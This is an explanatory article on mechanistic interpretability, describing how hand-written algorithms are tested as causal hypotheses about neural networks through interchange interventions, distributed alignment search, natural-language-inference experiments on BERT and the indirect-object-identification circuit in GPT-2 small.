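# Hand-written algorithms as hypotheses about how neural networks compute

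## How a hand-written algorithm becomes a testable claim about a network

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations whose constants, often many millions of them, come from training rather than from a programmer. Training pushes the network towards correct outputs but does not specify the procedure for computing them, and reading the constants one by one does not help much in finding it. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover this procedure by studying the network's internal computations.

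In one standard method for studying how a neural network computes, a researcher writes a short algorithm for the task by hand and hypothesizes that the network computes the same intermediate quantities and combines them in the same way. The researcher then changes the network's internal state partway through a computation and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm implies. Researchers have applied this method to logical inference between sentences, addition, bracket matching and grammar, and to networks that play board games.

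### From a task to a causal model

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) discuss a puzzle that psychologists have long given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of items and has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes for (circle, circle, star, star), because both pairs match, and for (circle, star, moon, square), because neither does. The answer is no for (circle, circle, moon, square), because only the first pair matches.

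Someone solving this by hand will probably check whether the first pair matches, check whether the second does, and compare the two results. Those two results are quantities that appear in neither the input nor the output. Task analysis means finding such quantities and working out what each depends on.

The next step is to write them down as a causal model. A causal model has variables, a set of possible values for each, and a rule for computing each variable from others. In the model of the puzzle, the items are A1 to A4. B1 is 1 if A1 equals A2 and 0 otherwise, B2 is defined the same way for A3 and A4, and the output C is 1 if B1 equals B2. Running the model means setting the values of A1 to A4, then computing B1 and B2, and then C.

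A researcher can also intervene on the model by overriding a variable's rule and holding the variable at a chosen value. With (circle, circle, moon, square), B1 is 1, B2 is 0 and C is 0. If B2 is held at 1, C becomes 1, although the last two items still differ. No ordinary input produces that combination, but the model still specifies what C should be. The researcher can test these additional predictions in a network, as well as its ordinary outputs.

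### What there is to intervene on

The network is usually a transformer, the design behind today's language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model used in many of these experiments, each vector has 768 numbers. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the next steps using the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads, 12 in each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, move information from earlier token positions to the current one. Each layer also has a small feed-forward network (an MLP) that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into logits, raw scores for every possible next token.

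All of these numbers follow from earlier numbers by fixed rules, so a network is also a causal model, though a huge one. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of addition in the language model Llama, represents both the hypothesis and the network as causal models. Whether the network "implements" an algorithm then depends on how the two models are related. Causal abstraction is the relation that holds when interventions on the small, readable model (the high-level model) have the same effects as matching interventions on the network. It can hold even when the network's connections are far denser than the high-level model's.

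### Hypothesis, alignment, intervention

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. It has three stages: formulating a high-level model, searching for an alignment between its variables and parts of the network, and testing the alignment by intervention. They suggest linguistics and cognitive science as sources of candidate models, but their worked example is simpler, a network that takes three digits x, y and z and outputs their sum.

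A person adding three digits x, y and z would probably add x and y first, then z. As a causal model, this has an intermediate variable S1 = x + y, a variable w that copies z, and the output S1 + w. The inputs and output already have obvious counterparts in the network, but S1 and w need proposed locations, L1 and L2. A location might be a group of neurons in some layer, and each proposal is called an alignment. A real network has many candidate locations, so this stage involves searching through them.

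The test is the interchange intervention, also called activation patching. It uses a base input, whose answer may change, and a counterfactual input, which supplies the replacement value. For example, the base can be (1, 2, 3) and the counterfactual (4, 5, 6).

1. Run the high-level model on the counterfactual input and note S1, which is 4 + 5 = 9.
2. Run it on the base with S1 held at 9. The output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, where it would normally be 6.
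3. Run the network on the counterfactual input and save whatever numbers appear at L1.
4. Run the network on the base, overwrite L1 with the saved numbers, and let the rest of the computation finish.

If L1 really plays the part of S1, the network now outputs 12. An output of 6 would mean that L1 made no difference, and 15 that the swap had carried over the entire sum. One success proves little, so the hypothesis requires agreement for every base a and every counterfactual a′:

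C[S1 ← a′](a) = N[L1 ← a′](a)

Here C is the high-level model, N is the network, and the brackets mean "with this part set to the value it has on a′". Three digits allow 1,000 inputs and therefore a million ordered pairs. If the equality holds for every pair, and the corresponding equality holds for w and L2, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network.

The usual reason for taking the replacement from a second input, rather than using zeros or noise, is that the component then only takes values that occur when the network runs normally (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues 2025, *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods). Researchers also don't need to know beforehand how the network represents "9", because they can copy the representation from the second input.

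### Why a probe cannot settle it

An older approach that takes less compute is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a variable from the network's internal state. Recovering x + y from L1 with a probe doesn't show that the network computes x + y there and later uses it.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues built a tiny network to show that a probe can find a value the network doesn't use. Its three hidden units hold x + y, x + y + z and z. Their output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so only the complete sum reaches the output. A probe can read x + y from the first unit with perfect accuracy, but overwriting that unit with 9 while the network processes (1, 2, 3) leaves the output at 6.

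The same gap shows up in trained networks. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a transformer from Google, to judge inferences between sentences. Using probes, they could detect the logical relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location they tried, but interchange interventions identified only a few locations where that relation affected the answer.

### Scoring a partial match

Trained networks rarely satisfy the equality for every pair, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the proportion of tested pairs on which the network and the high-level model give the same output after the swap. Researchers commonly drop inputs that the network gets wrong even without an intervention, since those errors are not evidence for or against the interpretation.

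The score depends heavily on the choice of pairs. Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the counterfactual is (2, 1, 8). The first two digits sum to 3 in both, so the expected output is 6 with or without the swap, and even a location that plays no part in the computation passes. Geiger and colleagues therefore concentrated on pairs where the intervention should change the answer.

Middling scores are hard to interpret. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 small to evaluate formulas of the form "(p and q) or r". They tested the hypothesis that one location in layer 7 holds the final answer and got an IIA of about 0.78, well above chance. When they sorted the inputs by which swaps worked, the group that fitted the hypothesis consisted mostly of cases where "p and q" is false. In those cases the answer is r, so a location that tracks only r looks as if it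 holds the answer. The failed swaps, about 22% of the total, were a sign that the hypothesis had left out a variable, not noise around a nearly correct hypothesis.

*PLOT* (2026) notes that a high IIA supports the match on the pairs tested but does not by itself establish an exact abstraction. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) adds that the score depends only on the high-level model's output under intervention, not on the rest of its variables and rules.

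### Learning the alignment

Researchers initially looked for an algorithm's variables in a network by testing one group of neurons after another. This is slow, and it assumes that each variable has its own neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a two-neuron network to show how badly this assumption can mislead.

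The network computes "p and q", with true as 1 and false as 0, but its weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees before storing them, so each hidden neuron holds a blend of p and q. The output is true when the two neurons sum to more than 1.8. Suppose we run the network on the base input (false, true), but replace the neuron that seems to stand for p with its value from the counterfactual input (true, true). Under the hypothesis, this makes p true, so the output should be true. Instead, the neurons sum to about 1.54 and the network outputs false. Every such test succeeds if we rotate the hidden values back by 20 degrees before the swap and forward again after it, because the network stores p along a direction that doesn't line up with any single neuron.

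Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by gradient descent, the procedure used to train networks. It starts from a random rotation of the internal state at some layer. The method rotates the states from both inputs, copies a fixed number of coordinates from the counterfactual state into the base state, reverses the rotation, and runs the rest of the network. It then compares the output with the high-level model's output under the same intervention and adjusts the rotation to shrink the difference. The network and the high-level model stay frozen. The researcher still has to choose the layer and the number of coordinates.

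In a small network that solved the same-or-different puzzle perfectly, DAS reached an IIA of 100% for the model with two equality variables. The search over groups of neurons reached at most 60%. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also tried a rival model whose only intermediate variable was the identity of the first item. That model also gives the right answer for every input, but DAS could not raise its IIA far above 50%, which is chance on this task.

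DAS was also the best method for locating variables in the comparison by Mueller and colleagues. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark, in which one team improved on the earlier scores, partly by allowing non-linear maps in place of rotations. But with more freedom in the map, interventions can also succeed for the wrong reason. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on the map, almost any network matches any algorithm.

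### Circuit analysis starts from the components

Some of the best-known results came from circuit analysis, which works in the opposite direction. Researchers first look for the components that a behaviour depends on, then name the algorithm those components carry out.

The basic tool is ablation, which means removing a component's contribution to see what the network can no longer do. The crude version sets the contribution to zero. Wang and colleagues explain that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on the average one. They instead replaced each contribution with its average over similar sentences containing other names. This keeps information that is constant across those sentences, such as the fact that a head outputs a name, but removes information that varies, such as which name it outputs.

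Their other tool, path patching, replaces a component's output with its output on a different input, but only along chosen routes to later components. This separates a head's direct effect on the answer from its effects through other heads. They started at the logits and worked backwards, looking at each step for the heads that fed the ones they had already found. They then matched the resulting groups of heads to steps in a short algorithm.

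Mueller and colleagues judge the two kinds of work by different standards. A circuit is good if the network's predictions barely change when everything outside the circuit is fed counterfactual values. A variable in the causal model is matched to the right part of the network if intervening on either one has the same effect. Only the second test requires researchers to say what quantity a part of the network carries, which they do in the hand-written causal model.

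### Same outputs, different predictions

The commitment matters because many algorithms can produce the same outputs. A network that adds x, y and z might compute x + y first and then add z, or compute y + z first and then add x. Testing only the network's outputs cannot show which order it uses, because both give the same answer on every input.

The pair from the worked example cannot separate them either. If L1 held y + z, the swap would give 1 + 5 + 6, which is again 12. Change the counterfactual to (2, 4, 9) and the predictions come apart: 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 if L1 holds x + y, and 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 if it holds y + z. (If it held x + z, the answer would be 13.)

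Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, made this comparison on a real transformer. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it added three numbers x, y and z, each from 1 to 10, without error, and used DAS to look for each pairwise sum at every layer. Up to layer 4 the three numbers were still separate, and by layer 11 only the total was left. In the layers between, x + y fitted better than y + z or x + z, but was still only partly accurate. They attribute the better fit to the direction of attention, since at the position of y the network has access to x but not yet to z.

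They also tested a model whose one intermediate variable is the whole sum, x + y + z. It scored perfectly at every layer, but it is no help because it makes no claim about how the network adds. A hypothesis has to name some intermediate step before it can be wrong, and there are endless candidates, since one can always add useless steps to an algorithm without changing its outputs. The test only ranks the candidates that someone has written down. A researcher who had tried only y + z on this network would have got a middling score and no clue pointing to x + y.

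## Monotonicity reasoning in natural language inference

In the task of natural language inference (NLI), a network is given a premise and a second sentence. It outputs "entailment" if the premise makes the second sentence true, "contradiction" if the premise makes it false, and "neutral" otherwise. The usual training sets are SNLI and MultiNLI (MNLI), two large collections of labelled sentence pairs.

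Part of natural language inference follows a regular rule, based on a property linguists call monotonicity. Anyone who dances also moves, so "dance" entails "move". Negation reverses this, so "not move" entails "not dance", but someone who doesn't dance may still move. A position in a sentence is upward monotone if we can put a more general word there without making a true sentence false, and downward monotone if we can do the same with a more specific word. In an example of downward monotonicity from *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), "Mary didn't write a paper" entails "Mary didn't write a linguistics paper".

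A four-line program can apply this rule. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) wrote one in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* and tested whether BERT computes its answers the same way.

### The program and its dataset

The program, INFER, works on MoNLI (Monotonicity NLI). To build this dataset, the researchers took sentences from SNLI, picked a noun in each, and looked up more general and more specific nouns in WordNet, a lexical database. They kept a replacement only if it occurred in SNLI's training data and gave a natural sentence. Each pair of original and edited sentences gave two examples, one in each order. One is labeled entailment and the other neutral, so the labels balance exactly. MoNLI has 2,678 examples. In 1,202 of them the replaced noun is in the scope of "not", and the other 1,476 have no word that reverses the inference.

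INFER has one intermediate variable, lexrel, which can take two values: "forward" if the premise's noun is the more specific one, and "reverse" if it is the more general one. The four lines are:

1. Compare the two nouns and store their relation in lexrel.
2. Check whether the example contains "not".
3. If it does, return the opposite of lexrel.
4. If it doesn't, return lexrel.

An output of "forward" means entailment and "reverse" means neutral. For example, the premise might be "The three children are not holding plants" and the second sentence "The three children are not holding flowers". Plants are the more general category, so line 1 sets lexrel to reverse. Line 2 finds "not", so line 3 returns forward, meaning entailment. With the sentences in the other order, lexrel is forward and the answer is neutral. Deleting "not" from both sentences swaps the two labels. INFER gets every example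 right because it describes how the researchers built the dataset.

### What the networks answered

BERT trained on SNLI scored 94.4% on the examples without "not" and 2.2% on those with it. Guessing would give 50%, so its errors were very consistent. The network gave nearly every negated pair the label it would have had without the negation, as INFER would if we deleted lines 2 and 3.

One possible explanation is that only 38 SNLI training examples have negation in both sentences. MNLI has about 18,000 such examples, but adding it to the training data hardly changed the result. Geiger and colleagues then fine-tuned on part of the negated examples, split so that none of the substituted nouns in the test set appeared under "not" during training. For example, the network might train on people, instruments and food, and be tested on dogs, buildings and balls. BERT's score on negated examples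 rose to 90.0%.

| Network | SNLI | MoNLI without "not" | MoNLI with "not" | With "not", after fine-tuning | SNLI, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 78.9 | 64.6 | 22.9 | 95.5 | 65.9 |
| BiLSTM | 81.6 | 73.2 | 37.9 | 93.5 | 74.6 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 86.6 | 39.4 | 96.2 | 56.9 |
| BERT | 90.8 | 94.4 | 2.2 | 90.0 | 90.5 |

(All figures are percentages. A BiLSTM reads text one word at a time in both directions, and ESIM adds attention between the two sentences.)

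BERT was the only one of the four to learn the negated cases without losing much accuracy on SNLI. But the scores are weak evidence for INFER, as the researchers acknowledge. Even the bag-of-words network, which ignores word order, passed the test after fine-tuning. A BERT with no pretraining reached 62.3%, so the dataset probably contains statistical cues to the right label.

Larger networks of the same period had the same trouble with negation. In *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024) changed either the nouns or the surrounding sentence, and measured how often the network's answer changed when it should and when it shouldn't. RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, got about 94% on MNLI. When the nouns changed, its answer changed in 61% of the cases where it should have and 34% of those where it shouldn't.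 When the surrounding sentence changed, the two rates were about equal, so the sentence's monotonicity had little visible influence on the answer. Extra training on HELP, a small dataset of monotonicity problems, improved the network's responses to both kinds of change but cut its MNLI score to about 67%.

### Searching BERT for lexrel

The fine-tuned BERT mostly gave the same answers as INFER, so Geiger and colleagues looked for lexrel inside it. They considered 36 locations, three in each of BERT's 12 layers: the premise's noun, its replacement in the second sentence, and a marker at the start of the input, from which BERT makes its final classification. Probes could recover lexrel at all but two of these locations, so probing did little to narrow the search.

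Suppose the base input is the plants/flowers pair with "not", for which lexrel is reverse and the answer is entailment. In the counterfactual input, "pugs" becomes "dogs", so lexrel is forward. If a location holds lexrel and the network uses it, copying the vector there from the counterfactual run into the base run should change the answer to neutral, because the "not" in the base still reverses the relation. Copying from a pair in which "trees" becomes "elms" should leave the answer unchanged, since lexrel is reverse there too.

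Testing every ordered pair of examples at one location takes about 7 million swaps, and testing all 36 locations would have taken almost 300 million. The researchers therefore ran a random sample of swaps at each location and ran the full set only at the most promising one, the vector above the replacement noun in layer 3.

INFER did not hold across the whole dataset, so they looked for subsets on which it always held. They drew a graph with one point per example and joined two points if the swaps in both directions gave INFER's answer. INFER is an exact abstraction of the network on any clique, which is a set of points that are all joined to one another. They required the clique to include both values of lexrel, so that some swaps should change the answer.

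Finding the largest clique in a big graph is generally intractable, so the researchers used a greedy procedure that discards the least connected examples until only a clique remains. It found four cliques, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples.

These cliques are small. The largest covers 3.7% of MoNLI, and all four together cover 9%. Swaps within a clique make up only about 17,000 of the 7 million swaps, or 0.24%. The largest clique involves just 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific nouns, which the researchers take as a sign that it reflects a coherent area of meaning. They calculate that if swaps had a random effect on the output, the expected number of cliques with more than 20 examples would be below one in 100 million. That baseline is fairly easy to beat, though, because it treats swaps as independent, whereas swaps among similar sentences probably tend to succeed or fail together.

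The researchers regard the cliques as a lower bound on how far BERT follows INFER, for several reasons:

- They tested only one location on every pair.
- BERT might keep lexrel in different places for different inputs, and they assumed a single place.
- They swapped whole vectors, though the variable might occupy only part of one.
- A greedy search can miss larger cliques.

These are all good reasons to expect that a better search would find more agreement, but we can't tell from them how much more. The 2020 data are also compatible with a network that follows INFER for some nouns and does something else for the rest.

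### A larger program: MQNLI

A four-line program has little room for internal structure. In the 2021 paper that set out the three-stage procedure, Geiger and colleagues applied it to a much bigger program, on a dataset called MQNLI (Multiply Quantified NLI). Its sentences have a quantifier ("every", "not every", "some" or "no") on both subject and object, with optional adjectives, adverbs and negation. For example, "every baker happily eats some stale bread" contradicts "some angry baker does not eat some bread".

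The labels come from a program based on natural logic, a theory of inference that works directly on sentences rather than translating them into formal logic. The program aligns the two sentences word by word and works up a tree. At the bottom, "stale bread" entails "bread". One step up, "some" preserves the relation, so "some stale bread" entails "some bread". Adding the verb and adverb gives "happily eats some stale bread", which entails "eats some bread". The negation and the subject then turn this into a contradiction between the full sentences. Each phrase node has one of seven possible relations, and each quantifier or negation has its own rule for transforming the relation beneath it. Nouns, verbs and modifiers in matching positions are either identical or unrelated, or one is missing, so nearly all the difficulty is in combining them.

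Geiger and colleagues trained BERT and a BiLSTM on 500,000 examples. Both learned the training set almost perfectly, but on new combinations BERT scored 88.5% and the BiLSTM 46.3%. The best earlier result, 80.2%, came from a network built with the same tree structure as the program. A natural hypothesis was that BERT did well because it had learned something like that tree.

BERT's training data also included pairs of phrases cut out of the sentences, such as "stale bread" and "bread", labeled with the relation that the program computes for them. Without these pairs, BERT's score fell to 54.5%. So if BERT does represent such relations, we can't say that they emerged from sentence labels alone. The BiLSTM was trained on the same pairs but didn't benefit in the same way.

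#### One node at a time

The researchers tested the tree one node at a time. For each node above the words, they wrote a reduced model with a single intermediate variable. The reduced model for the object noun phrase, for example, computes the relation between "stale bread" and "bread", then computes the final label from that relation and the remaining words in one step. They searched for each variable in BERT's hidden vectors at the positions of the words it depends on and of the special tokens. The best match for the object noun phrase was in layer 4, at the position of the adjective in the premise.

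This makes the search manageable but leaves the tree's structure partly untested. Even if the reduced models for the object noun phrase and the verb phrase both pass, the network might compute the verb phrase relation directly from the words, without using the noun phrase relation, because neither reduced model represents how one relation feeds into the other.

The researchers again measured success by the size of the largest clique, this time counting only cliques that contained at least one pair for which the swap should change the answer. At each location, they ran a swap for each of the million ordered pairs from a sample of 1,000 examples that the network had labelled correctly. For almost every node, BERT's largest clique included a significant share of the examples. The BiLSTM's cliques were much smaller.

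Clique size is a strict measure in one respect, since a single failed swap keeps two examples out of the same clique. If 95% of swaps succeeded and the failures were scattered at random, the largest clique among 1,000 examples would have only about 70 members. The measure is also lenient, because only one pair in a clique has to involve a change in the answer, so a large clique could consist mostly of pairs where the swap should leave the answer unchanged. IIA, which later work adopted, avoids the first problem by averaging over swaps.

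#### Accuracy without the structure

The contrast between BERT and the BiLSTM fits the idea that structure explains success, but it compares only two networks, and only BERT was pretrained. A later experiment separated accuracy from structure. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on the swaps themselves, adjusting its weights until interventions had the effects that a reduced model predicts. The reduced model's variable was the relation between the two verb phrases, including their objects. Accuracy and IIA both rose to nearly 100% when the researchers placed this variable in layer 6 or later.

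They also trained BERT more conventionally, on extra sentences made by swapping verb phrases between examples. This network also got the labels almost perfectly right, but its IIA was very low. The test covered only locations above the premise's verb, so the relation might have been elsewhere. Still, a network can label MQNLI examples almost perfectly without computing the program's variable where the researchers expect to find it.

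### One relation or two words

In the 2023 paper that introduced DAS, Geiger and colleagues tested another BERT fine-tuned on MoNLI, which solved the task perfectly. They added a second variable to INFER for the presence of "not" and searched for both variables in the vector above the marker at the start of the input. IIA was 100% in layer 9 with 256 rotated coordinates for each variable, so by the usual standard this BERT implements INFER. The nearest alignment to individual neurons did no better than chance.

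They then kept the first rotation fixed and trained a second one to find, in half of the coordinates that carried lexrel, the identity of just one of the two nouns. The second rotation reached an IIA of 97% to 98%.

The original test could not have revealed this. If a location holds both nouns, copying its contents also copies the relation between them, so every swap has the effect that INFER predicts for lexrel. To tell these cases apart, we have to copy one noun without the other. Suppose the base has "mammals" in the premise and "animals" in the second sentence, with no negation, while the counterfactual has "pugs" and "dogs". Lexrel is forward in both, so if the location holds only the relation, no swap there should change the answer from entailment. If it holds the two nouns, copying only the second one makes the network compare "mammals" with "dogs", and the answer becomes neutral.

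Geiger and colleagues concluded that the apparent entailment relation was a "data structure" containing the identities of two words. The method doesn't split every variable this way. On the same-or-different puzzle, the corresponding test stayed at chance.

The 2023 results can't settle whether the network computes an entailment relation or only stores the words, because they include the decomposition test only for layer 9. The network has to compare the nouns somehow, since the right answer depends on both, but INFER doesn't specify a layer for the comparison, which could happen after layer 9. The network might also never compute lexrel as a separate quantity. It could combine the two nouns and the negation in a single step and still give INFER's answer every time.

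"Word identity" may also be too strong a description. The test always replaced the premise's noun with a more general or more specific one, so a network that recorded only how general each noun is could get these cases right without representing which nouns they were. The scores also come from the training pairs, and the paper's main text and appendix disagree about which of the two nouns the test concerned. The hypothesis that layer 9 stores lexrel as a single relation still fails, because one bit for "forward" or "reverse" could not be separated into either the identities of the two nouns or their levels of generality. But the replacement hypothesis has been tested much less than the original one.

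### Negation in newer language models

Research on newer models has mostly studied negation without the general and specific nouns. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) examines Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In these models, attention carries information from "not" to the concept it applies to, and the middle layers build a representation of the negated concept. The models also suppress the original concept, but this contributes less. Attention in late layers can provide a shortcut around this mechanism, and disabling the shortcut greatly improves accuracy on negated prompts. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports a related effect, in which attention heads that support the answer to the original prompt attend less to that answer's tokens when the prompt contains a negation.

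INFER compares two nouns first and then reverses the result, whereas these models apply "not" directly to a concept. The tasks differ too much for this to count against INFER, but a program that applies negation last is only one way to get the right answer.

*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) is the recent work closest to the MoNLI experiments. It used DAS on Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini without fine-tuning them. The models read one or three statements and classify a claim as true, false or undetermined. Given "John did not visit PlaceA", the claim "John visited PlaceA" is false, and "John visited PlaceB" is undetermined.

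Their high-level model first checks whether a statement and the claim describe the same event, setting m to 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. It also gives each sentence a polarity, +1 for affirmative and −1 for negative, and multiplies the two polarities to get the relative polarity ρ. The output is true if m × ρ is +1, false if it is −1 and undetermined if it is 0. The model captures the reversal in INFER's third line but has no counterpart to lexrel, because it only checks whether two events match exactly.

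Doan and colleagues checked more carefully than earlier studies which variable they had found. For instance, copying ρ from an example where both polarities differ from the base should not change the answer, while copying either polarity alone should reverse it. They ran several such controls for each variable and reported the lowest IIA among them, so that a high average couldn't hide a failure. At the end of the claim, this lowest IIA was over 99% for ρ in both models, about 90% for m, and between 68% and 88% for the separate polarities.

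They then copied ρ from examples in which the events didn't match into examples in which they did. When ρ had the same value in both, the answer should have stayed the same, but it did so in at most 13.5% of cases. When the values differed, the answer reversed more than 99% of the time, as it should. The copied state therefore reversed the answer almost regardless of the value it was supposed to carry. The training of the alignment may explain this, because whenever a training pair took ρ from an unmatched example and the base had a match, the correct result was a reversal. Another possible reason is that the models compute ρ only when the events match, since it isn't needed otherwise.

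Doan and colleagues point out that, even among matched events, ρ is indistinguishable from the decision between "true" and "false". A subspace that holds the finished answer would pass the same controls. The individual polarities are easier to distinguish from the answer, but they also had the lowest scores.

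## Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues mostly started from a circuit in GPT-2 small and worked towards a short algorithm, whereas Geiger and colleagues wrote INFER first and then looked for it in BERT.

The task is indirect object identification (IOI). The network reads an unfinished sentence, for example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and has to supply the next word. The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the obvious wrong answer is "John", the subject. Three steps are enough to get it right:

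1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, using 100 first names and short lists of places and objects. They varied the order of the two names at the start so that order alone wouldn't reveal the answer. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small assigned a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

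### The example sentence, step by step

An attention head decides where to look by comparing a vector at its current position, the query, with another vector at each earlier position, the key. It then copies information, the value, from the positions that match best. According to Wang and colleagues, the example sentence goes through the network like this:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record where it was. Induction heads get the same information by a longer route. A previous token head has already recorded, at the word "went", that the word before it was "John". The induction heads match that record to the second "John" and attend to "went".
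2. At the final word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John", pick up this information and add it to the queries of the name mover heads.
3. The name mover heads, also at "to", attend to earlier names and copy the name they attend to into the output. With their queries altered in this way, they attend mostly to "Mary".

Wang and colleagues match these three stages to the three steps of the algorithm, but the first match is loose. Duplicate token heads respond to any repeated token, even in a random sequence, and none of the heads in the circuit collects a list of names. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

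| Class | Heads | Attends from | Attends to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | word after first "John" | first "John" | records the preceding word |
| Duplicate token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | records the repetition and its place |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | word after first "John" | does the same by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | "to" | second "John" | turns name movers away from "John" |
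| Name mover | 3 | "to" | "Mary" | copies "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | "to" | "Mary" | lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | "to" | varies | takes over if name movers are removed |

### Tracing the circuit back from the output

The researchers found these heads by path patching, starting at the logits. For each test sentence, they made a second one from the same template with three unrelated names, so no name was repeated and there was no single plausible answer. Then, one head at a time, they replaced the head's output at the final word of the test sentence with its output from the second sentence, but only along the direct path to the logits.

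Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Replacing heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (numbered by layer, then head, both from zero) lowered the logit difference. Replacing 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so those two normally work against the right answer.

The first three looked like copying heads, since on average they placed 59% of their attention on the right name. To check, Wang and colleagues calculated from the weights what each head would output if it attended only to a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

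The researchers next asked why these heads attend to "Mary" and not "John". GPT-2 reads from left to right, and the first mention of "Mary" comes before the repetition, so the key there can't contain information about the repetition. That left the queries as the explanation. Path patching into the queries identified four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When the researchers patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", so they called these four heads S-inhibition heads.

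These heads place about half of their attention on the second "John", so the researchers looked for heads that affect the values there. They found two duplicate token heads and two induction heads. They then traced back through the keys of the induction heads and found the previous token heads 2.2 and 4.11. They also searched through the keys of the S-inhibition heads and found three more heads, whose attention patterns were less clear.

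The evidence is weaker for the early parts of the circuit. Wang and colleagues say they ran out of time to check, by examining the weights, that the duplicate token heads detect repetition and copy positions. They also left the MLPs out of the analysis. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them made the network unable to do the task.

### How much the circuit recovers

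To test the circuit's faithfulness, or how closely it matches the full network's performance, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full network's 3.56, so it recovered 87% of the effect.

Faithfulness is easier to achieve than it sounds. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, which left out the negative heads, the backup heads and three heads whose roles are less clear, came within 0.1 of the full network, closer than the complete circuit did. If a network has two mechanisms that each suffice for a task, a circuit containing only one of them can be perfectly faithful while omitting the other.

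Wang and colleagues therefore added a second criterion, completeness. We remove the same set of heads K from both the circuit C and the full network M, and compare what is left:

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

Here F is the average logit difference. If the circuit contains everything the network uses, this gap should be small for every choice of K. There are too many sets to test, so the researchers sampled some at random and also removed whole classes of heads. The gaps were small in both cases. They then built sets greedily, adding whichever head widened the gap most, and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit and the network can therefore behave very differently after the same removals. The greedy sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers had no interpretation of them.

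A third test, minimality, checked whether every head in the circuit is needed. For each head, the researchers first removed a suitable set of other heads. Removing the head itself then changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

These tests check only which heads belong in the circuit. Their scores would be the same under any other description of what the heads do, so testing whether the heads carry out the three steps requires intervening on the information that passes between them.

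### The network mostly points to a place

Step 2 of the algorithm removes a name. If the S-inhibition heads carry out this step, they should send the name "John". We can test this by replacing their output with the output they produce on the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The repeated name is still "John", and only the position of its first occurrence has changed, so a network that deletes "John" should still answer "Mary".

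Wang and colleagues ran this test on their whole dataset, and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so on average the network now gave the wrong name the higher logit. The S-inhibition heads had steered the name movers away from the first of the two names, which is "Mary" in the original sentence.

The researchers call this information the position signal. There is also a token signal, which identifies the name itself. By changing the layout and the names of the second sentence separately, they could keep or reverse either signal, or make the token signal irrelevant by using unrelated names. These are the average logit differences that resulted:

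| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The two effects are roughly additive. With P as the position signal (1 if original, −1 if reversed) and T as the token signal (1, 0 or −1), the logit difference is about 2.31P + 0.99T, with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the token signal, and the right answer still has the higher logit when only the token signal is reversed.

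The position signal comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. Altering the position information in their output lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as altering it in the S-inhibition heads. Replacing their output with output from a sentence that repeats a different name in the same place had less than 8% of that effect. The signal probably encodes how far back the name was first mentioned, since lengthening the start of the sentence didn't change the result as long as the distance between the two mentions stayed the same.

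So the second step of the algorithm specifies the wrong variable, or at least the less important one. The mistake shows only when an intervention separates the repeated name from its position, because the two identify the same thing in every test sentence.

### Backup heads and copy suppression

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the network to fail. Other heads had changed their behaviour and were now raising the right name's logit.

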